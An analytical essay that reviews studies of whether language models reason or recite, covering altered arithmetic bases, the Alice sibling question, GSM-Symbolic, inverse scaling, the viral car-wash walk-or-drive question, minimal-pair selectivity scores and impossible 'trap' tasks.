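Models that make different kinds of mistakes could all score 38.6%. One might carry at nine on some sums and at ten on the others, while another might always use the rule of carrying at nine but often make errors in applying it. The wrong answers would help to tell these apart, which the percentage alone can't do. For 35 + 47, a model that writes 82 has carried at ten, while one that writes 73 has used the right rule in the units column but left out the carried 1.

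A model may also have a narrow procedure, which is the possibility Wu and colleagues favour. For example, column addition that always carries at ten works for every base-10 sum, so it is more than a list of associations, but it fails in base 9. A drop in performance on the altered version is therefore evidence against a general procedure, but much weaker evidence that the model has no procedure at all. Wu and colleagues conclude that one model can both reason and recite. They base this partly on their finding that models that did well on a usual task also tended to do well on its altered version.

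Wu and colleagues' evidence that GPT-4 recites memorized answers is mixed. As the sums grew from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorization, since longer sums are no harder for a model that has stored the answers. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and GPT-4 is unlikely to have stored the sums of most of them. The slower decline could also come from more practice with the base-10 procedure, since a well-practised procedure would lose less accuracy on longer sums than a badly practised one.

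### Harder, ambiguous or misprinted

An altered problem may simply be harder. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 needs an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. In another of their tasks, a model had to name a particular note of a famous tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it to the new one, which adds a step to the original task.

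GPT-4 did much better in base 8 than in base 9, even though base 8 is further from base 10 and requires carrying more often. With a single worked example, it scored 97.3% in base 8 but only 48.1% in base 9. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because it would have made base 8 scores lower. GPT-4 probably did better because programmers use base 8, so it appears more often in training text. This is perhaps the study's most convincing evidence that familiarity matters even when two problems call for the same method. It doesn't show how familiarity helped, since frequent exposure could give a model stored sums or practice at carrying.

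An altered problem can also look like a mistake. Someone who types a famous riddle with a line missing has probably misremembered it, so answering the original may be helpful. Researchers can rule out this interpretation by stating in the prompt that the problem has been changed. GPT-4's score still fell from 100% to 61% on the altered card game, even though the instructions described it as "not the original SET game" and mentioned a "tweaked rule".

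The opposite confound is that a model can undo the change, as QwQ-32B did with the random strings in BlocksWorld. Wu and colleagues suspect that this helped models on their logic task, where a problem about dogs might become one about headphones. If so, the fairly small drop in performance there overstates how well the models reason from strange premises.

### Alice's brother

Changing only small numbers in a problem avoids most of these difficulties. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) used a question that most adults find easy in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*: Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have?

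If Alice has M sisters, each of her brothers has M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. For example, if she has three brothers and two sisters, each brother has three sisters. The tempting answer is two, the number of sisters given in the question.

The first version of this work, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), overstated the problem by using the phrase "complete reasoning breakdown" in its title and describing a dramatic failure in all the leading models. In the 2026 version, GPT-4o averages 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%, although many other models of the same period score at or near zero.

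The variation in results between versions of the question matters more than the averages. Nezhurina and colleagues used four pairs of numbers and asked GPT-4 each version 60 times. It was almost always wrong on one pair and almost always right on another. Random errors would have been spread more evenly. Ambiguity, such as whether Alice has half-siblings, doesn't explain the pattern either, because it is the same in all four versions. Whether GPT-4 answered correctly evidently depended on which small numbers the question contained, but a procedure for counting sisters should work equally well with all of them.

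A model can reach the correct number through bad reasoning. If Alice has four brothers and three sisters, each brother has four sisters, so a model that repeats the number of brothers is right by accident. Nezhurina and colleagues found such accidental correct answers among the weaker models and corrected the scores by hand. When the stronger models were right, their written reasoning was usually right too.

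Three control questions began with the same facts about Alice's family:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? (N)
- How many siblings does Alice have? (N + M)
- How many girls are there in total? (M + 1)

Models that had scored close to zero on the original problem did well on all of these controls, and the large swings between number pairs mostly disappeared. The last control is especially useful because it has the same answer as the original and needs the same addition. So the models could read the numbers, treat Alice as a girl and add one. They went wrong when they had to look at the family from her brother's side.

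### When a model has seen the test

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the Alice question became public. It scored close to 100% on the original and on a version with Bob in Alice's place, but much lower on an unpublished version that included both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the published question was in the training data.

To see whether leakage could produce such a pattern, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples generated from the original question. Its accuracy rose from around zero to nearly 100% on most of the number pairs. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but still did badly on the version with both. Leakage could therefore explain Claude's scores, though this doesn't show that it did. A model can also learn something broader than a memorized answer, since this one still worked with a new name, but much narrower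 than a way of counting siblings.

Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on newer versions of the problem to reduce the risk that the models had seen it in training. One version replaced brothers and sisters with male and female friends and added a sentence to remove ambiguity. DeepSeek R1 scored 58.8% on it and o1-mini scored 52.9%, but both models' scores still varied widely when the numbers in the problem changed. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning scored 0.3%, despite scoring 94.3% on a standard set of competition mathematics problems.

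The near-zero score in that last pair does not necessarily mean that the model was answering at random. On low-scoring versions of the Alice problem, models' answers tended to cluster on particular wrong numbers, so a consistent misreading may explain the low scores better than random failure.

Across three of the newer problems, the largest conventional models averaged well below 20%, while o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% and their scores varied only slightly. Nezhurina and colleagues caution that they can't rule out that the problems leaked into those two models' training data. Even so, training models to reason had a clear benefit. All of these models are now old, and the study covers too few kinds of problem to show how common the weakness was, as Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge.

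### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues applied a similar idea to a broader set of problems in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). They turned questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school maths problems, into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. In a separate test, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

Suppose a library buys 12 novels and 9 atlases, and 4 of the atlases have green covers. How many books did it buy? The answer is 21. A model that has learned that a smaller number near the end of a question usually needs subtracting will subtract the 4 and output 17.

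Mirzadeh and colleagues reported lower accuracy after both kinds of change and took this as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. Whether a small drop from new numbers means anything is partly a statistical question. If a model has a true accuracy p, its score on a set of n problems has a standard error (roughly, the typical size of a chance deviation) of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model is right 90% of the time, its score on a set of 100 problems has a standard error of 3 percentage points. It could therefore easily score 92% on one set and 87% on another of equal difficulty. Finding the same drop in many models is weaker evidence than it seems, because a set that happens to be hard will be hard for all of them. Changing the numbers in a problem can also make the arithmetic harder, in which case a real drop would still not show that the model had memorized the original.

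Nezhurina and colleagues, who are themselves critical of language models, object more directly. They argue that *GSM-Symbolic* gives no conclusive evidence of a breakdown in strong models, and that GPT-4o and even the small Llama 3 8B handled the changed problems well. This seems right for the problems with changed numbers. Sampling error is often a plausible explanation when a model loses a few points, but not when it goes from almost always right to almost always wrong, as GPT-4 did on the Alice question.

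A large drop in accuracy when a problem includes an irrelevant clause would be hard to attribute to chance, but it wouldn't show that the model cannot add. People seldom mention a detail for no reason, and school problems almost never include irrelevant ones. A model that subtracts the green atlases may be treating that detail as relevant because such details usually are. This is still the kind of mistake the association account predicts, since the model has applied a pattern that is usual in such questions but wrong for this one.

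### Redefined symbols and altered sayings

Larger models usually do better than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) reports on a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest produced 11 datasets.

One type of task redefines a familiar symbol. If the prompt sets π to 462, its first digit is 4, but a model that uses the usual value will output 3. Another type asks for an altered quotation, such as a version of "Actions speak louder than words" that ends in "pictures". The model only has to follow the instruction, but the more thoroughly it has learned the saying, the higher the probability it assigns to "words".

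McKenzie lists several causes of inverse scaling, including a preference for repeating memorized text over following instructions in the prompt. This preference is some of the clearest support for the association account because it becomes a bigger obstacle as models grow. But in the flipped-label experiments, larger models were better at overriding a word's usual meaning. Scale seems to strengthen both memory and the ability to follow a new rule, and which has more influence depends on the task.

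The trend also did not always continue as models grew. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the 11 tasks from the contest. On six of them, accuracy fell with size and then rose again. With one worked example in the prompt, all 11 trends became flat or U-shaped.

There is little newer evidence on redefinition. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro made mistakes with redefined Boolean symbols, so the error persists in models newer than those in the contest. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 ordinary benchmark problems on which larger open models do worse than smaller ones. Llama models with 70 to 405 billion weights scored 41–54% on these problems, while ones with 2 to 13 billion scored 48–68%. However, these problems don't contradict a familiar convention, and a search through a large collection for problems where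 bigger models do worse will find some by chance.

### How reliable are current models on easy questions?

The best models of late 2026 rarely fail an easy question, so the more useful measure now is how often they get it right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that are simple for people and grouped them into families of four close variants. They tested 18 models and compared three kinds of score:

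- how often a single answer is right
- how often a model succeeds at least once on a family in four attempts
- how often it succeeds consistently across a family

The five best models got 96–98% of single answers right and each solved every problem family at least once, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistent. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The weakest of the 18 models had a gap of 80 points between succeeding once and succeeding consistently.

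Random errors could account for much of the best models' fall from about 97% to 86%. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A lower consistency score therefore doesn't by itself show that changing the question made the model less accurate.

Visual perception also accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, on questions such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A model that miscounts the mugs may have a good procedure for counting but misperceive the picture. The remaining 27% includes the questions that matter most here. In eight of the families, a model must manipulate symbols strictly by rule and ignore their meaning, and in 13 it must follow instructions that go against what it would naturally write. Letting models reason for longer helped far more on text and symbols than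 on pictures.

The questions are not a fair sample of easy questions either. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The exam is good at finding remaining weaknesses but is a poor guide to how often they come up in normal use.

To tell random slips from sensitivity to wording, we need to compare repeated answers to the same question with answers to reworded versions of it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) did this with four models, using seven equivalent wordings of each question and five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, rewording a question changed whether the answer was right more often than repeating it did. On a test of common misconceptions, two answers from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6%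 of the time with the same wording and 17.2% with different wordings. The four models, which include GPT-4o, are all well behind the leaders on Kelly and colleagues' exam, so the newest models may be less sensitive to wording.

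## Why do models advise walking to the car wash?

Models also get an ordinary, unaltered question wrong. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. When people began asking chatbots this in February 2026, the chatbots often recommended walking.

Research papers trace the car wash question to a Mastodon post of 15 February, whose author got the answer "walk" from ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral. *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026), a Taiwanese news story published two days earlier, describes a ChatGPT conversation that had already spread around the world from a post on X. ChatGPT recommended walking because the distance was short and the car might get dirty on the way. A Taiwanese influencer who repeated the test got the same advice from ChatGPT, while Gemini's reply was to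 drive, with a question about whether the user planned to wash the car by telekinesis.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses the car wash question to introduce a set of similar traps. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away. With no other instructions, the model recommended walking in all 20 trials. In about 70% of the wrong answers across Jo's experiments, the model treated the question as one about distance, and in another 20% it added reasons such as saving fuel. In the remaining 10%, it acknowledged that the car has to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One of these answers told the user to walk over and then drive the car through the wash bay.

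Jo connects this to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A reasoning system has to work out which facts stay the same when somebody acts, without being given a list of them. Walking to the car wash moves the driver but leaves the car at home. The question omits the car's location because most people don't need to be told.

The wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model linked "50 metres" with "walk" or applied a heuristic without checking that it suited the errand. The mistake looks like one the association account predicts, because a short distance is a surface cue (a feature of the wording that usually goes with a certain answer) and the usual advice about short trips is to walk. But "walk if it's near" is also a sensible rule of thumb, and applying it here would produce the same answer.

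### 53 models and 10,000 people

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a larger trial by Opper, a company whose software gives access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and fill in a reasoning field. On a single try, 11 of the 53 chose driving. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 15 were right between one and eight times, and 33 were never right.

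The written reasons show that some correct answers were accidents. On the single try, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten repeats it gave much the same argument every time but concluded that the user should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the right answer when it wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash anyway, but it still recommended walking.

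Many people thought that humans would fail too, so Opper had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people to choose between the same two options. Of these, 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the models did better over ten runs, and GPT-5 did about as well as the people, with seven correct answers out of ten.

The 71.5% is lower than one might expect. Some participants probably pressed a button without reading the question, but that can't easily explain the whole shortfall. If everyone who read the question had chosen driving, 57% of the participants would have had to pick at random to bring the total down to 71.5%. So a fair number of people who read it presumably chose walking. The comparison with GPT-5 is loose. A model that is right seven times out of ten gives different answers to the same question, whereas the survey shows that people disagree with each other, and those who chose driving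 might well do so every time.

In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, company scientist Chris Hay objects that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results support this only in part. Grok-4-1 was right eight times with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice and Sonar Reasoning Pro never, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and rather old model, was right ten times and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro only four.

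Thinking also did little for the small model Qwen3-8B. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) collected 210 answers from it under various instructions, half with thinking switched on, and the model recommended walking in 194 of them. Jo found that most replies without a recommendation had run out of space mid-reasoning. With four times the space, the apparent benefit of thinking nearly disappeared.

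IBM's article also quotes social media users who called the question unclear. The person asking says they want to wash the car, however, and although people sometimes walk to a car wash for other reasons, such as checking the queue, the replies that recommend walking seldom mention any.

### Moving the car wash farther away

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, give the most detailed account of what the distance does. They began with seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because a researcher can read the exact probability of each answer from such a model instead of counting replies. Four were Qwen3 models of different sizes, and the others were Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. Li and colleagues put the word "Final:" after the question and computed a score from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

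s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

The score s is positive when the model favours walking and negative when it favours driving. If the model gives "walk" a probability of 80% and "drive" 10%, walking is eight times as likely and s is about 2.1.

With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models gave walking a higher probability than driving in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2, meaning walking was nine times as likely, to 13.8, meaning it was about a million times as likely. They did little better on two similar errands, filling the tank at a nearby petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a nearby tyre shop. Across all three errands, they got 9 of 108 prompts right.

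Li and colleagues then moved the car wash to 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. Driving is correct at all of them. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense when the shop is near and driving when it is far. If a model treats the need for the car as decisive, its car-wash score should stay below zero at every distance d:

s_wash(d) < 0

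If the need for the car is only one more consideration, the car-wash score should follow the coffee-shop score, lowered by a roughly constant amount δ:

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ, where δ is negative

A hypothetical model has coffee-shop scores of 8 at 50 metres, 5 at 500 metres and 2 at 5 kilometres. If δ is −4, its car-wash scores are 4, 1 and −2, so it recommends walking at the two shorter distances and driving at the longest. Its answer at 5 kilometres is right only because the car wash is so far away.

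The real models behaved much like this. In all seven, the preference for walking weakened as the distance increased in the car-wash question, much as it did in the coffee-shop question. The average shift toward driving was between 2.0 and 10.1. The six models that failed at 100 metres switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

A shift of 2.0 divides the odds of walking by about 7, and one of 10.1 divides them by more than 20,000. Something in the car-wash question therefore pushed each of these models toward driving, in some cases very strongly, but at short distances the push toward walking was stronger. The abstract's description of the models as forgetting about the car is therefore not quite right.

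The evidence that the shift is constant is less solid. Li and colleagues rely partly on the correlation between the two curves, which was at least 0.80 for every model and errand. But correlation doesn't measure how steep the curves are. If the car-wash score fell only a tenth as fast as the coffee-shop score, the two could still correlate perfectly. Six of the curves cross from walking to driving, which is more informative because they could not cross if the need for the car determined the answer.

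The car-wash question differs from the coffee-shop question in two ways: the trip requires a car, and the question mentions one. The word "car" makes "drive" more likely in many kinds of text, so word association could explain the shift. A better comparison would mention the car and the car wash in both questions and change only the errand.

### The model that said "drive"

Unlike the other six models, GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six wordings of the car-wash question, with an average score of −2.4, and in 16 of 18 prompts across the three errands. These answers alone might suggest that only GPT-OSS-120B accounted for the need for the car.

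GPT-OSS-120B's scores at other distances suggest that it passed because it favours walking only weakly. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it scored only 0.9, which means walking was about two and a half times as likely as driving. The car-wash question lowered its scores by 2.5 on average, a smaller shift than in some of the models that failed, but enough to make driving the more likely answer at every distance. Its car-wash score still fell as the distance grew. Li and colleagues conclude that it balances the same two influences differently.

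This explanation is plausible, but the falling curve alone is weak evidence for it. A model that treated the need for the car as decisive could also become surer of driving as the distance grew, since distance is another reason to drive. The explanation is attractive because the model's weak preference for walking to the coffee shop accounts for its right answer without assuming that this model has any special grasp of the errand.

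The answer also depended on how researchers asked. GPT-OSS-120B had to fill in its reasoning in Opper's test, and it chose driving only once in ten tries. The distance experiment's score comes from the first word after "Final:", before the model has written any reasoning. It measures the model's immediate inclination, which can differ from its answer after working through the question.

### Distance against the goal

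The March 2026 version of the paper emphasized that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence on the answer as the goal. To measure this, Li and colleagues replaced either the distance or the phrase about cleaning the car and recorded how much the score changed. They then divided the size of the change from replacing the distance by the size of the change from replacing the goal.

The ratio depends heavily on the replacement text. For Qwen3-8B, text that contradicted the original distance moved the score by 30.3, while text that contradicted the goal moved it by 0.8, a ratio of 38. Neutral replacements for the distance and the goal moved it by 5.0 and 0.7, a ratio of about 7. Across the six models that failed, neutral text gives ratios between 1.2 and 19. For GPT-OSS-120B, which the March version did not include, the ratio is 0.5, so the goal mattered more than the distance.

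The March version already contained the neutral measurements for the six models, but it took its headline figure from the contradictory text. The September 2026 revision reports both ranges, treats the measure as qualitative and bases its conclusions on the distance curves. That seems right, because contradicting a distance changes the facts of the problem, and dividing by a goal effect close to zero produces a large ratio almost regardless of the distance's effect. The distance had the larger effect in most of the models, but there is no good basis for saying that it was 38 times as large.

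### Why "drive" can be the wrong reason to pass a model

A model can answer "drive" because it inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving. Suppose the same person is instead going there to buy a gift card. They no longer need the car there, and walking is better. Only a model that based its first answer on needing the car there will change its answer.

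The car-wash question can't distinguish between these models, and neither can any other test in which the hidden requirement always applies. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, for example, got ten out of ten in Opper's test, but "walk" was never the right answer, so its score could reflect understanding or just a tendency to answer "drive".

Li and colleagues therefore use minimal pairs, in which a small change removes the requirement from one of the two versions. Let p_A be the probability that the model chooses the cautious option (driving, in this case) when the requirement applies, and p_R the probability that it makes the same choice when the requirement has been removed. Its selectivity is

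S = p_A − p_R

A perfect model always drives in the first version and never in the second, so S = 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always drives has S = 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that flips a coin. To put selectivity on the same scale as accuracy, Li and colleagues average the model's accuracy on the two versions:

balanced score = ½(p_A + (1 − p_R)) = (1 + S)/2

The model that always drives gets 0.5, although its accuracy on the usual kind of test would be 100%.

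For example, on 100 such pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time the requirement applied (p_A = 1.00) and 18.4% of the time when there was no longer any reason to (p_R = 0.184). Its selectivity is therefore 0.816, and its balanced score is (1 + 0.816)/2 = 0.908. Its usual answer changed when the requirement was removed in 81 of the pairs and stayed cautious in the other 19.

### A hundred pairs

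Li and colleagues wrote the 100 pairs so that the two versions differ as little as possible. In one pair, a couch becomes a lamp and nearly all the other words stay the same. A person can't carry a couch home but can easily carry a lamp, so the sensible choice reverses. The two versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average.

Five people judged each version of a scenario, and a pair qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the better option in each version. The models then chose between two labelled options, seven times per version. These are some of the results:

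| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
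| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models in the full comparison were cautious without reason more often than they missed a real requirement, so ordinary accuracy made every one of them look better than its balanced score. It also changed their order. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on questions where the requirement applies but fourth on balanced score, and GPT-5.4 drops from seventh to ninth. (Pairs change the verdict on remedies too, since a prompt that raised GPT-5.4's ordinary accuracy in an earlier test did not improve its selectivity.)

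Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, who scored 0.867. The gap between people and the best models is uncertain, though, because the margins of error for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all include 0.867. The human figure is also too high, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because they used the same ratings to choose the pairs. This excluded scenarios that divided the raters, which are the ones on which people would have scored badly. The human figure also varied between batches of pairs, from 0.801 in the first to 0.952 in the second. The same pool of 22 people rated all the batches and sometimes saw revised versions of scenarios they already knew.

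Forcing a model to choose between two options may also hide what it would normally say. In an ordinary conversation, it could recommend driving and add that walking is fine if the user only wants a gift card. But free replies need a grader, which can be unreliable on this task. When Li and colleagues included the original requirement in GPT-5.4's grading instructions, it marked as wrong nearly every correct answer to the versions without that requirement.

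The models may also have been trained on discussion of the car-wash question, since the researchers ran them in July 2026, five months after it went viral. The pairs were new, but a model trained on that discussion could have learned that short everyday questions of this kind tend to be traps, and so become cautious on both versions. Such caution doesn't raise selectivity, which is one advantage of the measure. The viral question also can't explain all of the excess caution, because Llama 4 Scout came out in April 2025, before the question spread, and was cautious without reason more often than any other model.

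### When something has to be there

Excess caution turned up in every kind of question, but missed requirements did not. Li and colleagues sorted the 100 pairs by the type of hidden requirement and pooled the results of the ten models:

| Hidden requirement | Pairs | p_A | p_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object must be at the destination | 16 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| The chosen means must be able to do the job | 22 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
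| A precondition must hold | 21 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| The service must be on offer | 24 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| A step or time window must be met | 17 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

In the last three kinds, the models almost never missed the requirement. When an object had to be at the destination, as in the car-wash question, they missed it about 27% of the time on average, but results varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such mistakes, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model to answer the car-wash question correctly in the distance experiment, was right 48% of the time. This supports the view that its earlier success came more from a slight bias against walking than from accounting for the car's location.

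There are only 16 pairs of this kind, and Li and colleagues hadn't planned this breakdown in advance. However, their earlier, larger test of 14 models on 500 prompts showed a similar pattern. The models averaged 84.2% on prompts with a hidden requirement, but only 61.5% when the requirement was that an object be present, compared with 82–93% for the other kinds of requirement. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest overall score, at 70.6%.

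In the March version, models had as much trouble when the question stressed speed or convenience as when it stressed a short distance, provided an object had to be present. So part of the difficulty seems to be keeping track of the object. A question about moving a 500-pound safe upstairs mentions the weight, which suggests hiring movers. The car-wash question has no comparable hint, so the model has to work out that the car stays behind when its owner walks.

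The two versions of the paper differ on whether a weaker cue makes these questions easier. In the March version, Li and colleagues found no consistent effect and concluded that models had trouble recalling the requirement, not that the requirement was competing with the cue. They counted a model as right on a question only if all ten of its answers were right. For the revision, they scored each answer separately and compared only the 19 scenarios that had strong, medium and weak versions of the cue. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak one. The newer comparison is fairer because it uses the same scenarios at each strength. It also agrees with the distance curves, in which the cue and the requirement have opposing effects.

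### Is adding up reasons the same as word association?

It is tempting to read the distance curves as proof that models only link words, but a system can add up influences without relying on word association. Probability theory itself recommends addition in some cases. If two pieces of evidence, e₁ and e₂, are independent given the answer, Bayes' rule for updating beliefs says that

log odds(walk | e₁, e₂) = log odds(walk) + log LR(e₁) + log LR(e₂)

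Here log odds(walk) is the log of the ratio of the probability of walking to that of driving. LR, the likelihood ratio, is how much more likely the evidence would be if the answer were "walk" than if it were "drive". Someone guessing how a stranger will travel ought to reason this way. A short distance makes walking more likely, an errand that involves a car makes it less likely, and neither fact is conclusive.

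The mistake in the car-wash case is to treat a requirement as just one consideration to be weighed against others. Walking won't get the car washed, so the need for the car should decide the answer however short the distance is. A model that weighs that need against the distance is using a method that works for many everyday decisions but fails when one consideration should override the rest. This fits the definition of a heuristic better than that of a bare association between "near" and "walk". It also explains why the models got other questions right without treating the requirement as decisive. When Li and colleagues varied the price of something, or the distance over which someone had to carry a heavy purchase, most models chose correctly at every value because the requirement happened to outweigh the price or distance.

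But the curves fit word association equally well. "50 metres" could make "walk" more likely and "car" could make "drive" more likely, and the model could add these two tendencies together without ever representing where the car is. The minimal pairs don't rule this out either. "Couch" is associated with vans and "lamp" with carrying, so the changed word alone could change a model's answer. Although a model with low selectivity is not following the requirement reliably, one with high selectivity may still be relying on associations that happen to give the right answer.

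Li and colleagues state that their claims are about behaviour. They define selectivity by whether the answer follows the requirement, regardless of what happens inside the model. They go slightly further in one place, where they write that GPT-OSS-120B's computation is "of the same kind" as that of the models that fail. This is a reasonable guess because the curves are similar, but different computations can produce similar curves.

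In a first attempt to look inside a model while it was answering, Jo took parts of Qwen3-8B's internal state from just before its recommendation and fed them to a second model, trained to answer plain-language questions about such states. Jo asked the second model whether Qwen3-8B was going to say "walk" or "drive". It answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 replies that ended in "walk" and for five of the six that ended in "drive". It answered "walk" only 17% of the time on unrelated text, so it wasn't simply biased toward that word.

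If these readings are right, Qwen3-8B leaned toward walking even in replies where it went on to recommend driving. But six replies are very few, and the method is fragile. Jo tested it on internal states from the point where Qwen3-8B was already writing "walk". The second model identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases when asked to choose between "walk" and "drive", but in only two when asked simply what answer Qwen3-8B would give. Even accurate readings would not show whether Qwen3-8B leaned toward walking because of associations between words or because it weighed the distance as a reason.

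## Do the failures show a missing ability or one that is not applied?

In some of Jo's trials, the model wrote that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking, so it failed to apply a fact it had. Most of the wrong answers left out this requirement, so they don't show whether the model lacked an ability or failed to use one it had.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with two students. One passes a test by cheating, without knowing the subject, and the other knows the subject but is too anxious to pass. The paper argues that researchers readily accept that a language model can succeed without competence, but seldom that it can fail despite having it.

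A model can fail a task for reasons mostly unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, it may receive the word "strawberry" as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares the resulting mistakes to a problem of perception rather than thought. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model that can't answer in the format a test requires may still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating such probabilities as the model's competence and its replies to prompts as its performance. The format of the reply can't explain the car-wash failure, though, because Li and colleagues measured the probabilities directly and most models still favoured walking.

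If we excuse every failure by saying that the model has the ability but did not apply it, no experiment could show that a model lacks an ability. *Deflating Deflationism* accepts this excuse only if some plausible explanation accounts for the failure better than a missing ability does. To show convincingly that a model has an ability it did not apply, researchers would therefore identify an obstacle, remove it without giving away the answer, and find that the model then succeeds.

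### Impossible tasks full of numbers

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu and colleagues tried to do this with SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 tasks that can't be carried out as described. Each contains about six numbers on average, which can lead the model to start calculating. In one task, someone has to carry 300 kg of sand in an open funnel, at most 8 kg at a time and at 8 yuan a trip, and wants to know the number of trips and the cost. The arithmetic gives 38 trips and 304 yuan, but the sand would run through the funnel. In another, a student plans to start studying in two days to improve the result of an exam taken two days ago.

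A model avoids the trap if it identifies the problem and declines to make the plan. These are the results for six of the 12 models:

| Model | Avoided the trap | Never raised the problem | Noticed it and complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 23.9% | 33.2% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 59.7% | 16.1% |
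| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 59.0% | 23.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did best, and eight of the 12 models avoided fewer than 30% of the traps. Wu and colleagues selected tasks that strong models had failed, so these results don't show how often models fail in everyday use. They tested drafts on a rotating group of four models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If a model avoided the trap in a naturally worded draft, another model rewrote the task to hide the trap better. They kept up to five versions of each scenario, favouring those that produced the worst failures. The ranking may be skewed too, since all four models were also among the 12 tested. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, so nobody knows how many people would start working out the trips.

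The last column of the table is the most relevant here. In about 71% of its answers, GLM-5.1 either avoided the trap or noticed it and complied, and it complied in 62% of those. Wu and colleagues give a higher figure, 86.2%, but their calculation leaves out the answers in which the model noticed the problem and declined. Their figure also doesn't fit their other results, because it implies that GLM-5.1 noticed the problem only after starting on the numbers in about 7% of its answers, while the three columns above leave less than 1% for such cases.

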